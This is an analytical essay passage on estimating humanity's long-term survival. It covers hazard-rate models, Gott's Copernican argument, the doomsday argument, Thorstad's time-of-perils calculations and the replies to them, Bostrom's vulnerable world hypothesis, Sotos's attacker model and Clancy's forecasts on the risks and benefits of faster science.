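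For people alive today, uncertainty about a constant rate raises the estimated chance of surviving for a long time, but only up to a point. An estimated hazard rate of 1/t falls too slowly, as we have seen, so the chance of surviving forever is still zero. And if we are certain that the true rate is above some minimum, the estimated rate can't fall below that minimum. In the example with the two rates, the chance of lasting a million years is under 4%, and the chance of lasting a billion is practically zero, because even a risk of 0.01% per century is far too high over that many years.

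We can assign a real chance to humanity lasting a billion years or more only if we think the risk might fall to practically nothing or might never have existed. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives some reasons to think this possible, including that some of the suspected dangers may not exist. If it is impossible to build a superintelligent AI, for example, humanity does not face that risk in any century. The essay puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why it was not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the number was a subjective judgement. The number we choose largely determines our estimate of the chance of surviving a billion years, because nearly all the other possibilities end in catastrophe long before then.

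### Gott's estimate from humanity's age

Gott (1993), whom Sagan answered in *Pale Blue Dot*, estimated how long humanity will last without using any information about the dangers it faces. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* sets out the method, which Gott thought of in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. Caves (2000) quotes his account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If his visit fell at the start of that middle half, the Wall would last another 24 years, three times its age. If it fell at the end, the Wall would last another 2 years and 8 months, a third of its age. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

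Gott used a 95% confidence level for humanity. If we are in the middle 95% of human history, between 1/40 and 39/40 of it has passed, and the future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Humanity is 200,000 years old, so it should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Sagan quoted a lower limit of 12 years, but humanity's age alone gives 5,100. Gott's rule gives something a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y times its present age. By this rule, humanity has a 50% chance of lasting another 200,000 years and about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting another billion.

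Gott found it encouraging that the resulting total lifetime, 0.2 to 8 million years, resembles that of other species. In the PBS interview *J. Richard Gott III*, he compared it with 2 million years for the average mammal species and 1.6 million for *Homo erectus*. This is weak confirmation, because the top of the range is 40 times the bottom and nearly any mammal species would fit.

The main objection is that the rule works only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is, or who knows nothing else that bears on how long it will last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) illustrates this with dogs. In any large group of dogs chosen without regard to age, about half are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular twelve-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching twenty-four. Once we know the dog's age, its chances depend on how long dogs live,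 and assuming that we met it at a random moment adds nothing. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six that were over ten, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves says he would have won every bet.

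Caves accepts that the rule gives the right answer if our initial expectations favour no particular timescale, and he considers it the best guess available in that situation. We are not in that situation with humanity, because we know roughly how long mammal species last, and there is some evidence that a species' age has little to do with how much longer it will survive. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cites work by the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found that within a family of organisms the extinction rate is about the same for old species as for young ones. Studies of plankton differ on whether the rate rises or falls slightly with age.

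Gott's rule puts the chance that humanity will end in the next hundred years at about 1 in 2,000. It would have given nearly the same figure in 1900, before people invented nuclear weapons, because it uses only humanity's age, and the 81 years that nuclear weapons have existed are a tiny part of 200,000. The rule therefore can't show whether the present is unusually dangerous.

A related argument, usually called the doomsday argument, is based on the number of people instead of years. If humanity is going to spread through the galaxy, a billion times as many people may live in total as have lived so far, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence for us to be among the very first. According to the argument, we should be nearly certain that humanity will end early.

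Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, show that the doomsday argument's conclusion changes if the universe contains many civilisations. Every civilisation has early members, whether it lasts or not, so being early tells us nothing specific about our own. It does suggest that long-lived civilisations are rare, because otherwise most people would live late in one. If a long-lived civilisation has a million times as many people as a short-lived one, and we initially consider every possible share of long-lived civilisations equally likely, our chance of lasting is about 7%. The original argument, starting from even odds, gives about one in a million.

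The result depends heavily on what we assume about the number of threats civilisations face. Gerig and colleagues compare two sets of assumptions that give a civilisation almost the same chance of survival before the argument is applied. Afterwards, the chance is about 2% under one set and about 4 in a million under the other.

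## What the time of perils hypothesis has to claim

Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it is worth vastly more than relieving poverty or disease, because humanity's whole future depends on it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile. If the risk stays high, humanity doesn't have much of a future to save. He thinks the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to reconcile them, and his calculations show how short the dangerous period would have to be and how far the risk would have to fall afterwards.

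### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper, started from a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski had developed, partly in unpublished manuscripts. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that the risk in every century is the same, r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. If a century counts only when humanity gets through it, the expected value of the future is

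v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, say from 20% to 18%, and leave all later risks unchanged, humanity's chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%. Surviving is worth five centuries, this one and the four that survivors can expect after it, so the extra two percentage points are worth a tenth of a century.

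If the risk is only 2%, the same cut raises the chance of getting through from 98% to 98.2%. Getting through is then worth fifty centuries, and 0.2% of fifty is again a tenth of a century. In general, cutting the risk r by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by fr, and getting through is worth v/r. Multiplying these gives fv, which doesn't depend on r.

So in this model the level of risk makes no difference, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because the people we save go on to face the same dangers in the next. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, a higher risk makes it less valuable. One percentage point off a risk of 20% is worth a twentieth of a century, while one point off a risk of 2% is worth half a century.

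Making reductions in risk last longer doesn't help much. Eliminating all risk for the next ten centuries would add ten centuries to the expected future. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth would add only five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths would add 45 centuries.

The assumption that every century is equally valuable is the easiest to attack, since later centuries might have more people living better lives. *High risk, low reward* therefore repeats the calculation with each century worth more than the last. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one if value grows linearly, a hundred times as much if it grows quadratically, and a thousand times as much if it grows cubically. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

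| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth helps a lot, but least where the risk is high. Growth would be roughly cubic if humanity settled space in every direction at a steady speed, and Thorstad points out that at high risk this settlement would have to begin soon to make much difference.

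### A dangerous period that ends

To represent the time of perils hypothesis, Thorstad lets the risk stay at r for N centuries and then drop permanently to a lower level, the post-peril risk, which we can call q. By the same formula as before, a world that has reached safety is worth v(1 − q)/q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

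The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, and it is always less than one century. Nearly all the value comes from the part after it, the increase in humanity's chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth.

If existential risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by 2 percentage points. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century, so its chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. Safety is worth 999 centuries, which makes the cut worth about 16 centuries. The same cut is worth a tenth of a century if the danger never ends.

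| Post-peril risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(In one sentence of the paper's penultimate draft, Thorstad pairs the 160 with a post-peril risk of 0.1%. This is a slip, since his formula and his table both give 16.)

The time of perils hypothesis gives risk reduction a very high value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The later risk matters because it determines how much future there is to gain. If the dangerous period is short, each tenfold drop in later risk makes reducing risk during that period about ten times as valuable. A fall from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction.

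The dangerous period also has to be short. If the risk is 20% per century, each extra century of danger cuts the value of reaching safety by a fifth, because humanity has to survive that century too. Thorstad compares a dangerous weekend with a dangerous year. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend if a long, happy life is likely to follow, but someone facing the dangerous year would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time they have left.

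Even perfect safety afterwards could not make up for a very long dangerous period. Suppose the risk stayed at 20% per century for fifty centuries, then vanished until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years. Humanity would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching the ten million safe centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add less than four centuries to humanity's expected survival. If the dangerous period lasted only two centuries, the same cut would add about 160,000.

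If the dangerous period is short enough, the common-sense view that a higher risk is more worth reducing is right. With two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut in the present risk is worth about 2 centuries when that risk is 2%, and about 16 when it is 20%. The value peaks when the risk per century is about one divided by the number of dangerous centuries, which is 50% for two centuries and 10% for ten. Thorstad's conclusion that high risk weakens the case for reducing it holds only if the danger lasts a long time.

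The risk must also stay low. Suppose it falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries, but each later century has a 1 in 100 chance of being as dangerous as the present one. The value of the 10% cut then drops from 160 centuries to about 8. A future in which 99% of later centuries are safe is therefore much closer to the pessimistic case than it sounds.

### Other dangers and a shrinking population

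In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad looks at how other writers have calculated the value of reducing risk. One mistake, confusing risk over a billion years with risk per century, came up earlier in connection with Bostrom. The other two also bear on what the time of perils hypothesis has to claim.

One mistake is to ignore every risk except the one being reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, there would be ten billion people for a million years. On their most favourable estimate, the spending would cost 12.5 cents per year of life gained. But people who survive a pandemic could still die out from another cause. When Thorstad adds an overall risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending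 lowers the biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original figure would be about right if every other risk soon disappeared. So the total risk has to fall, including the risk from things nobody has invented yet, and not just the risk from the danger we are working on.

The remaining mistake concerns the number of people who would live in a safe future. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the scale of the future by imagining ten billion people at a time for 500 million years, or five million groups of ten billion. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, or two to three of MacAskill's groups.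 If this is right, the number of future people would be small even if existential risk fell to zero.

Nobody can know what fertility will be in a thousand years, and Thorstad advises caution about such projections. Still, very large estimates of what we gain by surviving depend on assumptions about population as well as risk.

Thorstad also considers a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts to settle the stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares two uses of a million dollars. The first is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, and the second slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The second has the higher expected value if the long-run risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving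 on, Thorstad calculates that the risk must be below about 0.15%. How low post-peril risk has to be therefore depends on how fast the value of the future grows and on what else we could do with the money.

### Who has to argue for what

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change that. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, he splits the version that supports very high values into four claims:

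1. Existential risk is startlingly high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
2. It will drop quickly, within a few centuries.
3. It will drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
4. It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

Each added claim makes the hypothesis less probable. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the claims together deserve a probability anywhere near 1%, or even one in 100,000. The distant future could unfold in countless incompatible ways, and since their probabilities can't add up to more than one, most of them must be very improbable.

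Claim 1 shouldn't count against the hypothesis here, because he addresses his argument to people who already accept that claim. Some critics go further and say that once we accept it, every path the risk could take looks surprising. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk of extinction was low for most of its history. If the risk is high now, it will either stay high or fall again. Staying at 20% century after century would also be strange, so we can't dismiss a fall just because it would be unusual. On this view, giving the hypothesis less than, say, 10% would be unreasonable without a positive argument that the risk will stay high.

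This is a good reply to anyone who treats constant risk as the default. It gives less support to the hypothesis itself, which needs the risk to fall soon, by a huge factor and permanently. The risk might instead fall slowly, or only to 1%, or rise and fall repeatedly, and in all these cases the future is much less valuable. Any feeling that people living 2,000 years from now would probably be safe comes partly from assuming that they survived. As we saw with the 1,000 civilisations, survivors have good reason to think their risk is low even if nobody's risk ever fell.

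The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that the hypothesis doesn't need to be probable. In *x risk agnosticism*, he grants that the risk might stay constant, but he thinks this is far from certain and that we should therefore give some credence to futures in which it falls to a sustainable level. In another essay, which Reflective Altruism quotes, he argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

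We can check this against Thorstad's numbers. Suppose we are unsure whether the risk will stay at 20% forever or fall to 0.01% after two centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in the first case and 160v in the second.

| Credence that the risk will fall | Expected value of the cut |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 16v |
| 1% | about 1.7v |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.26v |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.1v |

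If our credence in the time of perils hypothesis is 10% or 1%, nearly all of the expected value comes from the unlikely case in which the hypothesis is true. At a credence of 1 in 100,000, that case hardly matters. But if the safe period lasted a billion years instead, even that credence would bring the expected value back up to 1.7v.

Chappell is therefore right that showing the hypothesis to be unlikely isn't enough. The 2022 version of Thorstad's paper called it "probably false" and concluded that high risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing risk. For someone who goes by expected value, whether that follows depends on how improbable the hypothesis is. The later version calls the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, which still doesn't establish how improbable it is.

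In the blog post, Thorstad answers that we can't give a scenario a probability like 1% just because a lot would be at stake if it came true. He calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and compares it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God is reason enough to believe. The usual objection to the wager is that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. That would be terrible, but he would still give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

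The blog post also quotes an extreme example of this reasoning from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, we should expect 10⁴⁸ if humanity survives. He then suggests that the number might be far larger, and that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of this would dominate the expected total. If we can always name a larger number without lowering its probability to match, the conclusion depends on the number we choose and hardly at all on the evidence.

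In a reply posted three days later, Chappell says that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible at the outset, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. Thorstad's confidence is what seems extreme to him. He quotes a complaint from *x risk agnosticism* that Thorstad appears to rule out interstellar settlement within the next two thousand years, when nobody can be that sure about technology even a few centuries ahead. He also notes that we insure our homes against fire without expecting them to burn down.

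I don't think the carols are a fair comparison. Nearly everyone wants to survive, and many people will work to reduce the danger, while nobody has any reason to bring about the time of carols. Their motivation makes some fall in risk quite plausible, but it supports claims 3 and 4 much less, because people can badly want safety and still fail to cut the risk 10,000-fold, or to keep it there for a million years. Thorstad notes in *Three mistakes* that every generation would have to cooperate, though none could punish a later one for being careless. If one generation ran a 1 in 10 risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk for the average to be one in a million per century.

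Small probabilities also compound when an argument depends on several unlikely claims. Thorstad describes his strategy as "shedding zeroes". Suppose someone thinks that reducing existential risk is 10¹⁵ times better than the best alternative, but gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of only 1 in 100,000. That leaves a factor of 10¹⁰. Doubts about whether the population will grow, or whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities are tiny, reduce it further. This doesn't refute the case for reducing risk, since a large enough factor may still be large after all these reductions, but it does mean that the probabilities matter and that people have to argue for them.

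Both sides would make more progress by examining what could make the risk fall. Thorstad considers growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space, and finds none of them sufficient. He leaves out advanced AI, which he says raises too many questions for one paper. Many people who believe the hypothesis rely on AI most.

### If the hypothesis is false

The hypothesis would be false if existential risk is high and stays high, or if it was never high. At a constant 20% per century, humanity could expect to complete four more centuries on average, and would have about an 11% chance of completing ten. At a constant 1.3% per century, roughly what the superforecasters' estimate implies, it could expect to complete about 76. Both averages are far short of a million years, though neither implies that extinction is imminent.

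Reducing the risk would still be worth a great deal. If this century's risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth lowers the chance that everyone dies by 2 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves an expected 160 million lives, not counting people born later. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

The claim that even a minuscule reduction in risk outweighs almost anything else would no longer hold. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. If ten billion people live in a century, that is a hundredth of one life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

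The same would apply to other plans for the distant future, such as saving money for later generations. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance that anyone will be alive to benefit in fifty centuries is about 1 in 70,000. Thorstad observes that this gives us a reason to put less weight on the far future without claiming that future people matter less.

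## Why new technology could keep risk high

The time of perils hypothesis is true only if risk falls and stays low while people keep inventing things. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) gives a reason to doubt that this will happen by itself.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because a technology cannot be un-invented. So far, people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings or moderately harmful technologies). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

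His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had no way of knowing this. Suppose a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but other scientists would have worked out how to make the bomb, and nobody could have eliminated glass and metal. Sooner or later, people would have started destroying cities. If civilisation had collapsed and recovered, the survivors could have made the same discovery again.

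The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

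- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups in their own territory who are preparing something that almost everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many largely pursue their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

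He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear state can destroy its rival's arsenal by striking first, so each side is afraid to wait |
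| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | Ordinary greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends or expects | A physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

Type 1 does not require any single attacker to be able to devastate civilisation. If one person in a million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Scientists do make the kind of mistake that could lead to type 0, although it sounds the most far-fetched. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Other calculations, in 1945, had correctly shown that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

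Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Humanity could suffer this every few centuries without an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis is a weaker claim about existential risk than it sounds. He defines a separate version for existential catastrophes but doesn't argue for it.

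The low threshold makes the historical record more informative. Most people would survive devastation on this scale and remember it, so survivorship bias is much less of a problem than with extinction. The absence of black balls so far is therefore evidence that most inventions are safe, but it is weaker evidence about future inventions, which may be far more powerful.

### Four remedies

A vulnerable world could still survive, and Bostrom considers four ways to make it safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

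He thinks the first two can help only a little. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he would regard permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. Changing motives could help with type 2a, where a few governments matter, but not much with type 1. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. We don't know how many attackers a future technology would require, and it could be anywhere from one to many thousands. Halving the number of would-be destroyers prevents devastation only if there were enough of them before and too few afterwards. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five factors of ten, the chance of that is about 6%.

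That leaves policing, mainly for type 1, and global governance, mainly for types 2a and 2b. Some dangers would require both, because a worldwide pandemic could start in a single state that failed to monitor its citizens. For policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously records them while computers look for suspicious behaviour. Both capacities could make a tyranny permanent, but they would have to exist before the dangerous discovery, because they would take years to build and there might be only days of warning.

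A vulnerability can also close without any of this, if people develop an affordable defence. If no defence is possible and people don't forget the discovery, the world stays vulnerable permanently, so the black ball has created a state risk.

### A model with many possible attackers

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this kind of state risk. Suppose E actors (people, groups or states) each have the means to end civilisation, and each has the same probability P of using it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that none of them uses it in one year is (1 − P)ᴱ. Over y years, the chance that civilisation survives is

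C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey) ≈ e^(−EPy)

The approximation is good when P is small, and it shows that the hazard rate is EP per year. To find when the chance of destruction reaches 50%, we set e^(−EPy) equal to 1/2 and solve for y:

y = ln 2/(EP) ≈ 0.69/(EP)

If a million actors could each destroy civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any given year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. Sotos puts the number of such actors today at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. With two actors, even odds of lasting 1,000 years require each actor's annual chance of destroying civilisation to be no more than about 1 in 2,900.

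Sotos expects biotechnology to raise E enormously. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people each published at least five scientific articles involving genetic techniques. They can't end civilisation now, but he uses such numbers to estimate how many people might be able to exploit a future discovery. If all 180,000 could do so, and P were one in ten million, the median survival time would be about 39 years.

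So far E has been constant. If it grows at a rate r per year, the cumulative risk after y years is E₀P(e^(ry) − 1)/r, where E₀ is the number of actors at the start. Setting this equal to ln 2 gives

y = ln(1 + rT)/r

where T is the median survival time with no growth. If T is 600 years and E grows by 1% per year, this is ln 7/0.01, or about 195 years, which Sotos gives as approximately 190. By then there are seven times as many actors.

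Growth also greatly reduces the time gained by making people more trustworthy. Cutting P to a tenth raises T from 600 to 6,000 years, but with 1% growth the median survival time rises only from 195 to about 410 years. Each further tenfold cut in P adds about 230 years. Nothing can grow by 1% a year indefinitely, and Sotos warns against using this version of the model for long periods.

### Testing the model

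The risk of an attack depends heavily on whether actors decide independently. If 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking in a given year and decide independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is 63%. If they would all attack together, and only in response to the same signal, such as the outbreak of a war, the chance is 0.1%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Actors can also influence each other in ways that increase the danger, for instance if a failed attack inspires imitators.

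P is also unlikely to be constant, because it depends on screening, mental health, political conflict and laboratory safety, all of which can change. Sotos says that letting P vary around an average would only shorten survival. This is right if P differs between actors, because one person determined to attack makes everyone else's restraint irrelevant. But if we are unsure about a P that all actors share, the chance of long-term survival is higher than the chance calculated from the average P, as it was with the Stern Review's extinction rate.

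The model allows for defence, since E includes only actors whose attack would succeed. But if E is constant, defenders cannot gain ground. Sotos replies that they may not, because each attack may need its own defence. If a million attacks are possible and each defence takes a year, people could be vulnerable for a million years. A defence must also reach everyone in time, and governments must decide to use it. These are serious difficulties, but the million-year figure assumes that defences must come one at a time. Cleaner indoor air, for example, offers some protection against any airborne disease, including ones nobody has seen yet.

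Finally, a civilisation's survival time in the model ends when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space. That might be a collapse from which people recover. Far fewer actors could cause extinction than could cause such a collapse, so the model's short survival times are not estimates of how long humanity will last.

### Whether science is still worth its risks

Sotos had to assume a value for P, whereas Clancy used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to ask whether faster science would do more good than harm. Clancy defines the "time of perils" as a period in which many people can engineer dangerous new viruses, and assumes that pausing science for a year would delay the start of that period by a year.

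He begins with each group's median forecasts, for 2030, 2050 and 2100, of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of people. He raises them slightly, since forecasters may have given low numbers partly because they expected something else, such as AI, to transform the world first. He then roughly fits the forecasts with a single jump in yearly risk around 2037 or 2038. To estimate deaths, he assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%. The resulting increase in each person's yearly risk of death is the peril rate.

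| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Peril rate per year | 0.0021% (1 in 48,000) | 0.0385% (1 in 2,600) |
| Extinction risk per year | 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) | 0.023% (1 in 4,400) |
| Years of future at which the result reverses | about 19,000 to 91,000 | about 95 to 470 |

Clancy weighs the peril rate against higher incomes and longer lives. In his simplest version, a parent considers a child and a grandchild. One more dangerous year reduces the lifetime wellbeing of both the child and the grandchild by a fraction d, the peril rate. The extra science benefits only the grandchild, whose lifetime wellbeing rises by about 0.13% through income and 0.26% through health. The losses and gains are equal when 2d is 0.39%, so the break-even peril rate is about 0.2%. His fuller models put it at 0.13–0.15%. The experts' peril rate is less than a third of this and the superforecasters'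 is less than a sixtieth, so science is worth its risks on either forecast.

That calculation includes pandemic deaths but not the loss of everything that would have come later. When Clancy includes that loss, the result reverses under the experts' forecasts if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 to 470 years of the present world's wellbeing. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years.

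How long we can expect humanity to survive depends on whether the time of perils hypothesis, as Thorstad defines it, is true. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect about 400 more years, within the experts' break-even range. If risk fell to 0.1% per century after the perilous period, the safe period would be worth nearly 100,000 years, enough to reverse the result even using the superforecasters' forecasts. So the safer we think the distant future will be, the more reluctant we should be to hurry towards a dangerous period.

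Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because participants who were better at predicting other people's answers also gave lower extinction risks. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this estimated a 0.4% risk by 2100, while the worst fifth estimated 7%. This is weak evidence, because people with typical views would find it easier to guess what others think. A better reason is that the participants most worried about AI also rated natural catastrophes over ten times as likely as the least worried did, which suggests general pessimism. The biosecurity figures also come from only 14 experts.

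Clancy puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%. This combines a 1 in 4 chance that the experts are right, an even chance that slowing science could still delay the danger, and an even chance that faster science wouldn't also bring safety sooner. But a 6% chance of the experts' extinction rate is equivalent to a risk of about 1 in 70,000 a year, nine times the superforecasters' estimate. His assumptions also imply about a 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science shortens the dangerous period, which would offset some of this risk. He acknowledges that the unlikely bad case could dominate the calculation, but is reluctant to rely on a model for a question so far beyond historical experience.

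### Whether defences can keep up

The main reply to these arguments is that science produces defences as well as dangers. Clancy notes that American funding for infectious disease research rose sharply in response to AIDS, and again when people feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new academic papers concerned Covid. If faster science brings both the dangers and the defences sooner, humanity need not spend any longer in danger, and might spend less time in it. But redirecting research towards a threat works best after a warning, and the first use of a sufficiently destructive technology might leave no chance to develop a defence.

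Clancy also estimates how much an extra year of science would have to reduce extinction risk to make up for bringing the danger a year closer. In his model, the present era has a 2% chance of ending each year, so it lasts 50 years on average. One more dangerous year is about 2% of that, so science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk permanently by about 2% to compensate. He estimates that a typical year of science reduces ordinary mortality by about 0.26%. A reduction of that size would not be enough, so defensive research would have to do much better than average.

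One way to lower this risk is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1% risk of catastrophe per year until a defence exists. If the defence comes 20 years after the weapon, the total risk is about 18%. If it comes 5 years after, the risk is about 5%, and if it comes first, the weapon adds no risk. Bostrom would, for example, speed up work on better monitoring of disease outbreaks and discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium.

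Choosing the order in which technologies are developed requires some idea of what an invention will do before it exists. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, doubted in 1955 that anyone could keep useful and harmful technology apart for more than about a decade. A decade could still be long enough to develop a particular defence, but other dangers continue in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that delaying advanced AI for safety research makes sense only while each year of research reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk from other new technologies grows.

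Choosing the order also doesn't help if attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances. For risk to fall, the share of attacks that succeed has to shrink faster than the number of possible attackers grows, assuming each attacker remains as likely to attack as before. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% per year and the number of people able to attack grows by 1% a year. If better defences reduce the share of successful attacks by 1% a year, the hazard rate stays at 0.1%, and humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. If they reduce it by 2% a year, the hazard rate falls by about 1% a year. The yearly rates then add up to no more than about 0.1, which gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely.

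Risk can therefore fall even if attackers have the advantage today, as long as the balance keeps shifting towards defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly concludes that pushing the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours.

The prospects differ between fields. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest little, extra investment tends to help the attacker. It could help the defender instead if defenders became able to find nearly every weakness, since a software fix is easy to copy. The fix would still protect only organisations that installed it.

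Biological attacks look harder to defend against. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that engineered pathogens could multiply long before anyone develops a treatment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report treats how to shift the balance as an open question. Nuclear defense has also been discouraging. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to intercept incoming missiles, but never built a reliable defense.

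Some recent proposals try to give defenders a head start. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes ways to give defenders better access than attackers to AI tools for computer security, ranging from promoting access to denying it by default. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading technologies widely if they mainly help defenders, and restricting those that could help attackers cause a catastrophe.

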